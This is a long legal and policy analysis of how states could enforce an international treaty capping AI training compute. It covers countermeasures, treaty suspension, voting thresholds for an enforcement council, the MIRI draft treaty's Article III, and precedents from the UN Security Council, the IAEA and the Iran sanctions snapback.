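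But the Commission meant this category to be narrow, and not every breach of a disarmament treaty falls into it. Under the MIRI draft, an unapproved run of 2×10^22 FLOP is a breach, but it is a fiftieth of the cap and does not radically change any party's position. The category is also harder to apply to parties that have no frontier developers. Norway, for example, could easily keep its side of the agreement whatever others did, so a breach might not radically change its position. Norway could answer that the agreement also gave it a right to have nobody train models beyond the agreed limits, and that the breach took this right away.

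A run far above the cap probably injures every party, while a missed report or a run slightly above the cap probably does not. The drafters could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that lists the breaches they regard as radically changing every party's position.

### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

Parties that a breach does not injure still have some rights. Where the obligation protects a collective interest of the group, Article 48 allows any of them to demand an end to the breach and to claim reparation on behalf of whoever was injured. The Articles leave open whether they may back these demands with countermeasures. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose because its members and the states they consulted could not agree on this question.

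Of the 35 states that spoke on the point at the UN in 2000 and 2001, Jackson and Paddeu count six in favour, thirteen against and ten that urged caution. The supporters were the five Nordic countries and Mongolia, which, as a small state, regretted losing the option of collective action. China was among the opponents. James Kateka, a member of the Commission, argued that countermeasures threatened small and weak states and strengthened powerful ones further. According to the United Nations record, he complained that the new wording had brought collective countermeasures back "through the back door".

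Both Mongolia and Kateka had reasonable arguments. Breaking a promise made to protect everybody may injure no state in particular, and if only injured states can enforce the promise, perhaps nobody can. States have acted in such cases. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav airlines over the crisis in Kosovo, although its aviation treaty with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. Britain said that President Milošević had forfeited the right to insist on that notice. But the states able to take countermeasures are mostly the powerful ones, and Latin American governments in particular remembered a long record of armed reprisals on thin pretexts.

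Cyberattacks have revived the debate over whether states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures. Estonia said in 2019 that they could do so in support of an injured state, and New Zealand and Costa Rica have since been open to some form of collective response. France ruled out collective countermeasures in 2019, and in 2022 Canada saw too little state practice to conclude that the law permits them. In 2024 Dias still found insufficient evidence of a right to act in the general interest, though she thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine had increased support for one. An enforcement plan for AI that depended on such a right would therefore rest on disputed law, and China could cite its own objection from 2000.

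States can also cooperate without each claiming a separate right. Jackson and Paddeu distinguish five forms:

- independent but coordinated action, as when six supplier states each stop shipping chips on the same day;
- secondment, in which one state lends officials, such as customs officers, to work under the injured state's orders;
- joint action, in which several states carry out one measure together;
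- aid and assistance, for example passing on shipping records that help the injured state find the chips;
- proxy countermeasures, in which a state takes the measure itself at the injured state's request and on its behalf.

Jackson and Paddeu argue that all five are lawful if each of the cooperating states has its own right to take countermeasures. They find it plausible that a state without that right may lawfully assist, but they see objections of principle. Dias is more confident that such a state may assist, if the assistance breaks no other rule. Neither Dias nor Jackson and Paddeu accept that present law allows proxies. Jackson and Paddeu also reject the comparison with collective self-defence, where a state may use force to help a victim that requests help.

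The ban on proxies would matter a great deal for AI because so few states have any leverage. A small state harmed by a breach might have no chips to withhold. It could ask the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, to stop servicing those machines in the state responsible. If the Netherlands had never promised to keep servicing them, it could agree at once, since stopping would be mere retorsion. If it had promised, and no exception applied, it would need its own right to take countermeasures. It would have that right if the breach injured every party, and much of the dispute about collective countermeasures would then lose its importance.

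### Suspending the agreement

The law of treaties offers another response. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach allows other parties to suspend a treaty or, in some cases, to end it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose, as the cap itself surely would be. For a treaty with more than two parties, the number that must agree depends on the response:

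| Response | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| End or suspend the treaty for everyone | All parties except the one in breach |
| End or suspend it only towards the state in breach | All parties except the one in breach |
| Suspend it between oneself and the state in breach | Nobody else, if the breach specially affects the party that suspends |
| Suspend one's own obligations towards all parties | Nobody else, if a material breach radically changes every party's position |

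In an agreement with 30 parties, then, one ally of the offender could prevent the other 28 from ending it. A party acting alone can suspend the agreement but cannot terminate it, although many treaties contain a separate right to withdraw.

The Convention also requires a party that wants to suspend a treaty to notify the others and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. In three months, 10,000 chips could complete about 31 runs of 10^24 FLOP, so any party to an AI cap would claim special urgency. The United States might deny that the waiting period binds it, because it has never ratified the Convention, though it treats many of the provisions as customary law.

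Suspending a treaty does not release a party from the treaty's clauses on settling disputes. In 1972, when India argued that it had suspended its aviation agreements with Pakistan, the ICJ reasoned that one purpose of such clauses may be to test whether the suspension was valid.

### Giving up self-help, and states that never joined

The parties to an AI agreement could replace most of these rules with their own. Under Article 55, the Articles give way to special rules, and the law of treaties preserves any provisions a treaty makes for its own breach. The European Union's treaties rule out countermeasures between members, and WTO members have given up the right to retaliate on their own judgement.

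The exclusion of countermeasures should be explicit. A clause that lets a council call for sanctions would probably not be enough, because a state could take countermeasures without contradicting it. A pending case before the council would not automatically stop them either. The Articles require a state to suspend countermeasures only when the breach has ceased and the case is before a court or tribunal with power to bind the parties. Political organs such as the Security Council do not count as courts or tribunals here, and the American-Chinese Executive Council in the MIRI draft looks much more like a political organ than a court.

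A complete ban on self-help would be dangerous while either member can block the council, because a blocked council would leave an injured state with no remedy. A safer clause would require parties to wait perhaps ten days before acting, allow urgent freezes in the meantime, and restore their ordinary rights if the council failed to decide. The clause would still not stop a party from refusing to sell chips it had never promised to sell. A state that gives up large training runs might reasonably ask for a guaranteed supply of chips in exchange, and a later embargo would then be a breach unless the council approved it.

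A treaty does not bind a state without its consent, so a non-member that trains a model at a hundred times the agreed cap has not breached the treaty. Other states therefore have no grounds for countermeasures unless the non-member has also broken some other rule.

*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the same gap for stolen model weights. Britain does not accept that a foreign state violates a rule of sovereignty merely by entering a computer network without permission. If a foreign state copied weights from a British system and damaged nothing, Britain would have no clear legal wrong to respond to. It could use retorsion, or plead necessity, a narrow defence that requires a grave and imminent peril. A state worried about a non-member's training run would have the same two options, along with any security exceptions in its trade treaties, and would find it just as hard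 to prove that an unfinished model poses an imminent peril.

Kurosaki adds that when allies impose sanctions in parallel, each under its own law, they make no joint finding that anyone broke international law. Members of an AI agreement could coordinate an embargo against an outsider in the same way, but they should avoid calling it enforcement, because the outsider never accepted the agreement's rule.

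### Chips, assets and the cap itself

Refusing to sell chips is the easiest of the common measures to justify. Without a trade treaty it is retorsion, and between WTO members its legality depends mainly on the security exception. If a panel rejected that defence, the exporting state could try to justify the refusal as a countermeasure against the breach of the cap, but lawyers disagree about whether a breach of another treaty can excuse a breach of WTO law. The other conditions for a countermeasure are mostly easy to meet, because sales can resume on the day the breach ends and the state can begin by withholding only the most advanced chips if a complete embargo would be disproportionate.

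Seizing a foreign developer's assets is much harder to justify. International law protects foreign-owned property against uncompensated taking, so a seizure is retorsion only if it is a lawful penalty for the developer's breach of the seizing state's own law. Confiscation also fails as a countermeasure in most cases, because it is meant to be permanent. A temporary freeze is more defensible, although according to the United Nations record, another member of the Commission objected in 2001 that the effects of freezing assets are not really provisional. For example, at the price and lifespan assumed earlier, a one-year freeze of 10,000 H100s uses up about $78 million of their value, and lifting the freeze does not restore it.

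Countermeasures are also difficult to use because they have to target the state, while the assets belong to a company. In 2002 Mexico taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup, and later defended the tax as a countermeasure against American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. American producers sued. In 2007 one arbitral tribunal accepted that the defence could in principle work against investors, but found that Mexico's tax did not meet the conditions. Two months later, another tribunal decided that investors hold rights of their own, which a dispute between governments cannot take away. On the second view, an investment treaty would protect the developer's data centre even if its government had plainly breached the cap. Proposals to transfer frozen Russian assets to Ukraine avoid this problem where the money belongs to the Russian state, but they remain controversial.

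A state might also want to exceed the cap itself until the offender returns to compliance. This would almost certainly be unlawful as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the wrongdoer, and training a model above the cap would breach the state's obligation to every party. It would also be hard to reverse, because the new weights and what the engineers had learned would remain after the dispute ended. Article 60 is the better legal route, since it allows a party to suspend its obligations towards everyone if the breach radically changed every party's position. However, using it to exceed the cap would still leave the world with two models above the cap instead of one.

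The United States responded more mildly in 2023, after Russia announced that it was suspending New START, the treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The US government called the suspension invalid and publicly described its response as countermeasures. It stopped sending Russia data about its nuclear forces and the treaty's notifications about its missiles and launchers, but said it would keep to the warhead limits. A party to an AI cap could respond similarly by withholding its training reports from the offender, while still sending them to the other parties and keeping its own training runs below the cap.

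## Choosing how many must agree

A council that votes on a suspected breach can make two mistakes. It can authorise measures against a state that kept to the limit, or fail to authorise them against a state that did not. Requiring more members to agree makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The right number depends on how reliably governments read the evidence and on which mistake does more harm. One number is unlikely to suit both a ten-day freeze and an air strike, because a mistaken freeze wastes some computing time, while a mistaken strike kills people.

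### When any one state may act

Suppose five states could each sabotage a foreign data centre, and each wants only what is best for the world. Each estimates, with some error, whether sabotage would do more good than harm. If sabotage would be harmful, four states may see this and hold back, while the one that most overestimates the benefit goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse and compares it to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

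In the model, the actors' errors in judging an act's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor wrongly judges the act worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^N, or about 50 per cent with four actors and 58 per cent with five. The problem arises even though no actor is selfish and the errors average zero.

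The actors can share what they know, though they may still disagree afterwards. Each can also require a higher estimate before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, an actor should act only if its estimate exceeds zero by 0.54 standard deviations when there are two actors, or by one standard deviation when there are four. The actors can also hold a majority vote and abide by it, which in effect means following the middle estimate instead of the most extreme one.

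Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their view, because people who defied their contemporaries brought about much progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that other pressures may already have been holding people back too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, bases its reply to them on their concession.

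Some of these pressures apply to enforcement. An embargo costs the exporter sales and invites retaliation, so a state that is convinced of a breach may still leave enforcement to others. But a rival developer's home state gains when a competitor's training run stops, so it may be too quick to see a breach. The curse is therefore a better guide to how rivals will act than to how a small exporting country will.

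### Five judges

This example shows how much the number of votes required matters. Five council members judge the evidence separately. Each has a 5 per cent chance of seeing a breach if the suspected state has complied, and an 80 per cent chance if it has broken the limit. The last two columns assume that the suspected state is one of the five and always votes no.

| Yes votes needed | Complying state punished | Real breach stopped | Complying state punished, accused votes | Real breach stopped, accused votes |
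|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.97% | 18.5% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.3% | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94.2% | 0.05% | 81.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 73.7% | 0.0006% | 41.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 32.8% | 0% | 0% |

If any one member may act, nearly a quarter of complying states that come under suspicion are wrongly punished. Requiring a majority almost eliminates wrongful punishment and still stops 94 per cent of breaches. Requiring unanimity leaves two in three breaches unanswered, even though every member is honest and fairly well informed. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most doubtful member decides for everyone.

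Whether a majority is the best rule depends on the stakes. Suppose the council hears 100 complaints, 10 of which concern real breaches. On average, requiring two votes instead of three would stop about half a breach more and punish about two more complying states. This is worthwhile only if a missed breach is nearly four times as bad as a wrongful penalty, which could easily be true when the penalty is a short freeze on a very large cluster. Requiring four votes instead of three would let two more breaches through and spare only a tenth of a complying state, so it makes sense only if a wrongful penalty is about 20 times as bad as a missed breach, which may be true when the penalty is force.

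The number of parties that must agree has the reverse effect for a multi-party licence, the time-limited permission a chip needs to keep working. If all five parties must sign to keep the chips running, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing.

Vetoes also weaken deterrence. A government considering hosting a prohibited run will compare what it gains with the penalty multiplied by the chance that the council acts. When the council needs three votes of five, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter the government. Under unanimity the penalty must be about three times the gain, and if the government has a veto, no penalty is large enough. Delay has a similar effect, because the developer may already have copied the weights by the time the council acts.

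The figures for unanimity assume that each member votes on its own evidence alone, but a member might also consider how the others will vote. Its vote changes the outcome only if the other four vote yes. Suppose they do, each relying on separate evidence, and only one complaint in ten is sound. Even if this member's own evidence points the other way, the odds in favour of a breach are more than 1,500 to one, so it should vote yes. But if all five reason like this, their yes votes are no longer strong evidence of a breach, and the council may punish complying states far more often than the table suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in 1998.

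### When the judges share a source

Majorities are so accurate in the table because the five members make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on one intelligence report, they are right or wrong together, and every rule from one vote to five gives the same result. The council would then punish 5 per cent of complying states and stop 80 per cent of breaches, as a single judge would.

Sharing a report in only some cases is nearly as harmful. If members rely on a common report in half of all cases, a majority rule wrongly authorises measures in 2.6 per cent of cases against complying states, about 22 times the rate in the table. A unanimity rule still does so in 2.5 per cent, so requiring more votes no longer adds much protection.

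This has happened with weapons intelligence. The American claim in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose reports reached Washington through German intelligence. A government that heard the claim from both Washington and Berlin might have thought it had two sources. Allies can also vote as a bloc. If three of the five members always follow the same leader, that leader's judgement decides every majority vote, and the error rates are again those of one judge.

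Before the vote, a council could therefore ask each member to record where its evidence came from, and require at least two separate sources. An inspectors' report would normally count as one source, however many members had read it. Members will not always want to reveal this much, but they could tell the secretariat in confidence whether they had collected any of the evidence themselves.

### The accused state's vote

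An accused member can block enforcement for ever if the vote must be unanimous, but under a majority rule the council still stops 81.9 per cent of breaches. Barring the accused member from voting helps only if the drafters also lower the requirement from three yes votes to two of the remaining four, because an absent vote has the same effect as a certain no. The council would then stop 97.3 per cent of breaches and wrongly punish 1.4 per cent of complying states.

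The accuser is unlikely to be impartial either. If it always votes yes and the accused always votes no, a three-of-five rule authorises enforcement whenever two of the other three members vote yes. This would punish 0.7 per cent of complying states and stop 89.6 per cent of breaches. Barring both parties from voting and requiring two of the remaining three votes would give the same figures and make it harder for the losing side to call the decision a vendetta.

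It is not always clear which state is the accused. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips remotely in a third. All three governments may have something to hide. But a treaty that barred all three from voting would give members a reason to accuse more states, since each one added would remove a likely no vote. It would be safer to bar only the state that hosts the chips and the state where the company has its headquarters, and to have the secretariat identify them.

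Bostrom and colleagues consider another reason to exclude a nation from voting. In their example, four of five nations agree to follow a majority vote on a risky project, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest it may be unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others when it will not make the same sacrifice. By this reasoning, a state should have a vote on enforcement only if it has accepted in advance that the council may also act against it.

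The United States and China would find exclusion hard to accept. Because they host most frontier developers, they would be accused more often than any other state, and states with no developers of their own would judge them. But each would also gain a council able to act against the other, which it cannot have if both hold vetoes.

### Other ways to count

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) provides a respectable defence of vetoes. In its model, no outside power can make a sovereign state follow a decision, so a voting rule works only if the members who lose a vote prefer to comply anyway. Unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions, but majority rule does better in organisations that decide many questions and whose members have stable governments and tend to want the same things. A body of rivals that handled one serious breach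 every few years would not fit that description well.

However, enforcement does not need everyone's cooperation. To stop chip shipments to a state in breach, the council needs the suppliers to comply, but it does not need the consent of the accused. This favours a rule that gives weight to the suppliers' agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow their agreement through formal arrangements without signing it, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would then bear much of the cost of an embargo without having a vote on it.

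Constructive abstention lets a member stay out of a unanimous decision without blocking it. In European Union foreign policy, a member that abstains this way need not apply the decision but accepts that it commits the Union. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) reports strong support for combining unanimity with this option. It would help when a member is unconvinced or cannot afford to stop its sales, but an accused member would still vote no and block the decision.

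A supermajority rule, such as two-thirds or four-fifths, gives blocking power to groups instead of single states. It suits a government with a few dependable allies. The United States has more allies than China among the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. China would therefore probably refuse any threshold that the American group could reach by itself, and the United States would refuse one that let China and a few allies block any decision.

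Weighted votes appeal more to large states, but those states would have to agree on the weights. Weighting votes by chips would favour the United States, while weighting them by population would favour China over the United States. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes a body in which the European Union holds 45 per cent of the votes and no other member holds more than about 10 per cent, yet many decisions require unanimity. Weights can also conceal a veto. The International Monetary Fund's most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16.5 per cent.

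Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the main voting systems unsatisfactory in some way. They blame the difficulty of the design problem more than power politics, and propose quadratic voting as a solution in theory. Members would buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number bought, so one vote would cost one unit and three votes would cost nine. This lets a member who cares a great deal outvote several who hardly care. But an accused state cares intensely about the outcome whether it is guilty or not, so the other members can learn almost nothing about the breach from how many votes it buys.

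Under reverse consensus, the rule the WTO uses for trade retaliation, a measure goes ahead unless every member votes to reject it. The accuser will not reject its own request, so the vote rarely stops a measure. This is the one-vote rule in the table, which has a 22.6 per cent rate of wrongful measures. It is acceptable only if somebody reliable has examined the evidence first. Three independent experts with the same error rates as the council members, deciding by majority, would reduce the rate to 0.7 per cent. The complaining state gains most from the rule, and any government that expects to defend more cases than it brings has reason to refuse it.

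Automatic measures go further by starting before any vote. Chips might freeze when monitors detect training above the permitted size, and stay frozen until a majority votes to release them. If all five members vote, three votes decide the outcome, much as under an ordinary majority rule, but the chips are idle until then and the accused has to win the votes for release. The rule for stopping the measure matters as much as the trigger. If one member could veto the release, as a permanent member of the Security Council could under the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran, a single hostile state could keep the freeze in place indefinitely.

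Automatic freezes would hurt the leading developer most, because it could lose its lead. An American government would worry about false alarms that let Chinese companies catch up, and the Chinese government would have the same worry wherever its companies were ahead. A time limit on each freeze and compensation for mistaken ones might make the risk tolerable.

### Article III in two versions

The MIRI draft exists in two versions, which differ most over who decides. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. The version by Scher and colleagues has a coalition instead of the agency. Article III sets up the Executive Council in both versions, and several of the voting rules appear in later articles.

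| Decision | Agency | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes in the Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | At first, the United States and China |
| Inspect a suspected site | Majority | Consensus |
| Find a breach, call for sanctions or recommend force | Majority | Consensus |
| Exempt a training run from the cap | Two-thirds majority | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes |
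| Approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approved after 30 days of silence, unless the agency asks for more time | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Amend the treaty | No party objects | Consensus of the Council |

The agency's Council gives the five permanent members no veto, and Article III does not bar an accused member from voting. With 15 members, the accused's vote alone matters little. If all 15 judged independently at the rates used above, requiring eight votes would stop 99.6 per cent of breaches, or 98.8 per cent if the accused always voted no. If four allies also always voted no, the figure would fall to 68 per cent. These percentages are too optimistic because most elected members would have no satellites or spies of their own. The agency withholds information about declared runs until it finds a violation, and only then gives the parties enough to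 judge the matter, so members would mostly be judging those runs from the same information.

The quorum is a more serious weakness. Ten members must attend, so the accused and five allies, who could not win a vote, could still prevent any decision by staying away. The drafters could fix this by letting the Council decide without a quorum if it has to meet a second time.

Article III, as printed by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is also unclear about what counts as a majority. Inspections need "a majority", and Article X specifies a majority of the Executive Council, which presumably means eight votes. Another clause gives members 24 hours to seek consensus and then lets a majority of those "present and voting" decide. That clause is among the rules on technical changes, so it may not apply to breaches. If it does, and ten members attend but five abstain, three states could find another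 in breach. The ambiguity looks like an oversight, as the drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

The agency's use of one threshold for very different measures is a less accidental problem. Eight votes are enough to require extra monitoring or to recommend that states bomb a data centre, while exempting a training run or dismissing the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, takes a two-thirds majority. It would be more sensible to apply the two-thirds rule to recommendations to use force as well.

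In the coalition version, all "proactive" decisions of the Council require consensus. The article does not define "proactive", but the word surely covers finding a breach. If the United States and China judge third countries honestly and must both agree, they would punish only 0.25 per cent of complying states and stop 64 per cent of breaches. They would also have better evidence than most judges, because each runs its own verification. The Council may invite other parties to its discussions but need not give them a vote. If it later admits more members, each would have a veto, and with five members the Council would stop only a third of breaches by outsiders.

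The Council can never act against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting where power lies, and they are probably right that neither government would sign a treaty that let the other's allies order it to surrender its chips. But the treaty would then be weakest against the two states most able to break it. Both versions also allow a single party to sabotage or attack a suspected project before any vote. The coalition therefore requires the most agreement for an inspection, its mildest response, and the least for an attack.

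The agency version also leaves some veto power in place, because the inspected state must approve the inspectors. A state could lose the vote and then reject one team after another. The draft has the agency keep lists of approved inspectors, which would solve the problem if a state could not withdraw its approval after a complaint.

The parties would need to settle these points before signing. In the agency version, a single objection defeats an amendment, so any state that expected to be accused could keep its vote permanently. The coalition's two founders could change the rules whenever they agreed, without asking the other parties. Their own Article III contains a model for a modest compromise. The Director-General can tighten a training threshold immediately in an urgent case, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council extends it. The ten-day interim freeze described earlier could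 work the same way, if neither founder could veto it during those ten days.

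## How existing international bodies authorise enforcement

Governments already have several procedures for acting against a state or company that breaks an agreement, and any AI treaty will probably copy parts of them. Miotti's draft sends reports of dangerous development to the UN Security Council. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting large training runs, with nuclear inspection as one of its models. The World Trade Organization has long authorised retaliation. A much less familiar rule in civil aviation requires states to close their airspace to an airline that defies a ruling.

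### The Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms. Any UN member or the Secretary-General can bring a dangerous situation to the Council, but the Council does not have to act on it.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter (Articles 39 to 51) sets out the Security Council's enforcement powers. Under Article 39, the Council first determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter does not define these terms, and a threat need not involve a broken treaty. The Council found a threat to the peace in the human tragedy in Somalia in 1992 and in the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014. It could therefore act against a very large training run in a state that had never joined an AI agreement, where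 other states would have no grounds for countermeasures. It could also decide that a clear breach of the cap was not a threat to the peace.

Article 40 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council call for provisional measures before it decides anything else, without prejudice to anyone's rights. A request to switch off a cluster until inspectors have visited would fit this article well. Article 41 covers measures short of force, including the "complete or partial interruption of economic relations" and of communications. This wording is broad enough to cover chip sales, cloud contracts and data links, although the drafters in 1945 were thinking of railways and telegraphs. Article 42 allows the Council to use air, sea or land forces if such measures have proved inadequate or the Council thinks they would be, so it does not have to try sanctions first.

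A binding Security Council decision under Article 41 of the UN Charter solves most of the legal problems that a state faces when it acts alone. UN members must carry out the decision, and under Article 103 that duty overrides their obligations under other treaties. A government that stops chip exports on the Council's orders therefore does not need to justify the ban as a countermeasure. The Council can also target a company directly. Its December 2006 sanctions on Iran froze the assets of named organisations, and it could list an AI developer in the same way.

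The UN Security Council depends on states to enforce its decisions. The Charter's drafters expected members to provide troops under special agreements, but no member has ever concluded one, so the Council authorises willing states to use force instead. States implement sanctions through their own laws. Article 48 lets the Council assign a task to only some members, which would suit a chip embargo because a few supplier states could enforce most of it. Article 50 entitles those states to consult the Council about the economic cost, but not to compensation.

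The UN Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo four days later. A four-day response would be too late to stop a prohibited training run on 10,000 chips, but soon enough to stop one on 4,000. The Council did not authorise force until 29 November, and it gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw first.

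Disagreement among the permanent members often stops the Security Council from acting. A decision needs nine votes, and a no vote from any permanent member defeats it unless the question is procedural. An abstention does not count as a veto. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. Either the United States or China could therefore veto any enforcement measure against itself.

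States can also disagree about an authorisation after it is granted. In March 2011 the Council allowed states to use force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China, which had abstained, complained that NATO had exceeded its mandate, and Russia cited Libya when the two vetoed resolutions on Syria. Permission to act "against unsafe AI development" would invite the same complaint, because states could interpret it much more broadly than permission to cut power to a specified cluster.

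### From nuclear inspectors to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a political body of 35 states, none of which has a veto. If the Board finds that a state has not complied with its inspection agreement, Article XII.C of the agency's statute provides that the Board "shall" report the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

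On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote. The case concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been investigating since 2018, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities.

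The Board reported the finding to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, 454 days later, after putting it off three times. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report, lists Russia, China and Niger as the opponents. The word "shall" evidently set no deadline. A fixed number of days would have been easy to specify, although some Board members may have valued the delay because it left room for talks.

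The first time Iran was referred to the UN Security Council, sanctions came fifteen months after the IAEA Board found it non-compliant, even though no permanent member used its veto. NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* recounts that the Board made its finding in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed sanctions in December.

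When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) refers a country to the UN Security Council, the referral does not itself authorise sanctions or force. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the latest referral of Iran "an exercise in futility" because he expected Russia and China to stop Western pressure at the Council (AFP, in Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). The agency itself can do little more than end technical assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend a member's privileges. An AI secretariat could be stronger if it issued the licences that keep chips working, since it could then let a violator's licence expire.

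The IAEA has also lost much of its evidence on Iran. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that by November Iran had not given inspectors information about its declared nuclear material, or access to it, since the June 2025 war. Iran said inspections could not resume while the United States threatened it militarily. An AI inspectorate could lose access in the same way, and would then struggle to establish whether a developer had committed a new breach or returned to compliance.

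### Sanctions that return unless the Council objects

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore provided for the UN Security Council to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so that a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them.

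Any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), if no member proposed a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted the resolution, the old sanctions would return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day, a mechanism known as "snapback". Because the sanctions returned by default, a permanent member could use its veto to restore them but not to block them.

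UN sanctions on Iran returned without the Security Council determining that Iran was in breach, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reports that it had. The Council did not need to make that finding, because the notifying government only had to believe that there was a breach. One participant could therefore have brought the sanctions back by mistake. The belief was well founded here, because the agency calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, while the deal's limit was 3.67 per cent. An AI treaty could not always rely on such a clear measurement.

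Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025. The draft resolution to keep sanctions relief was put to a vote on 19 September, with four in favour, nine against and two abstentions. It was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also received only four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so a United Nations briefing gives that date while the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives 28 September.

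Thirty days was enough because the Council had written the sanctions years earlier, so nobody had to negotiate which goods to ban or whose accounts to freeze. The first sanctions had taken fifteen months, partly because members had to agree on those details during the dispute. Thirty days would still be far too long to wait during a large training run.

Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never returned, because the European governments had broken the deal themselves and so could not invoke it. A further argument, in a document that the United Nations (2025) circulated to members, is that a participant must begin with the deal's own dispute procedure. Britain, France and Germany answered that they had activated that procedure in January 2020, according to a report in the records of the United Nations (2025).

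Their other argument is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending every measure made under it. The resolution did set that end date, but its ninth paragraph cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The argument therefore succeeds only if the three governments that sent the August notification were not entitled to send it, and the resolution appoints nobody to decide whether they were.

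The same gap had caused trouble in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger the snapback despite having left the nuclear deal in 2018. It argued, in a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal could not change this. Thirteen of the 15 Council members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to proceed. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored it. In both years, the validity of the trigger depended on how many governments accepted it.

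Most of the Council agreed in 2025, but Russia and China could still obstruct the work that followed. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Council's sanctions committee for Iran, the 1737 Committee, still had no chair and could do no work, and that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 10 September Western members won a vote to hold a meeting about the committee by 11 to 2. The vote was procedural, so the veto did not apply, but the meeting decided nothing, according to ABNA's *Russia and China Reject Efforts to Revive UN Sanctions Mechanism Against Iran*.

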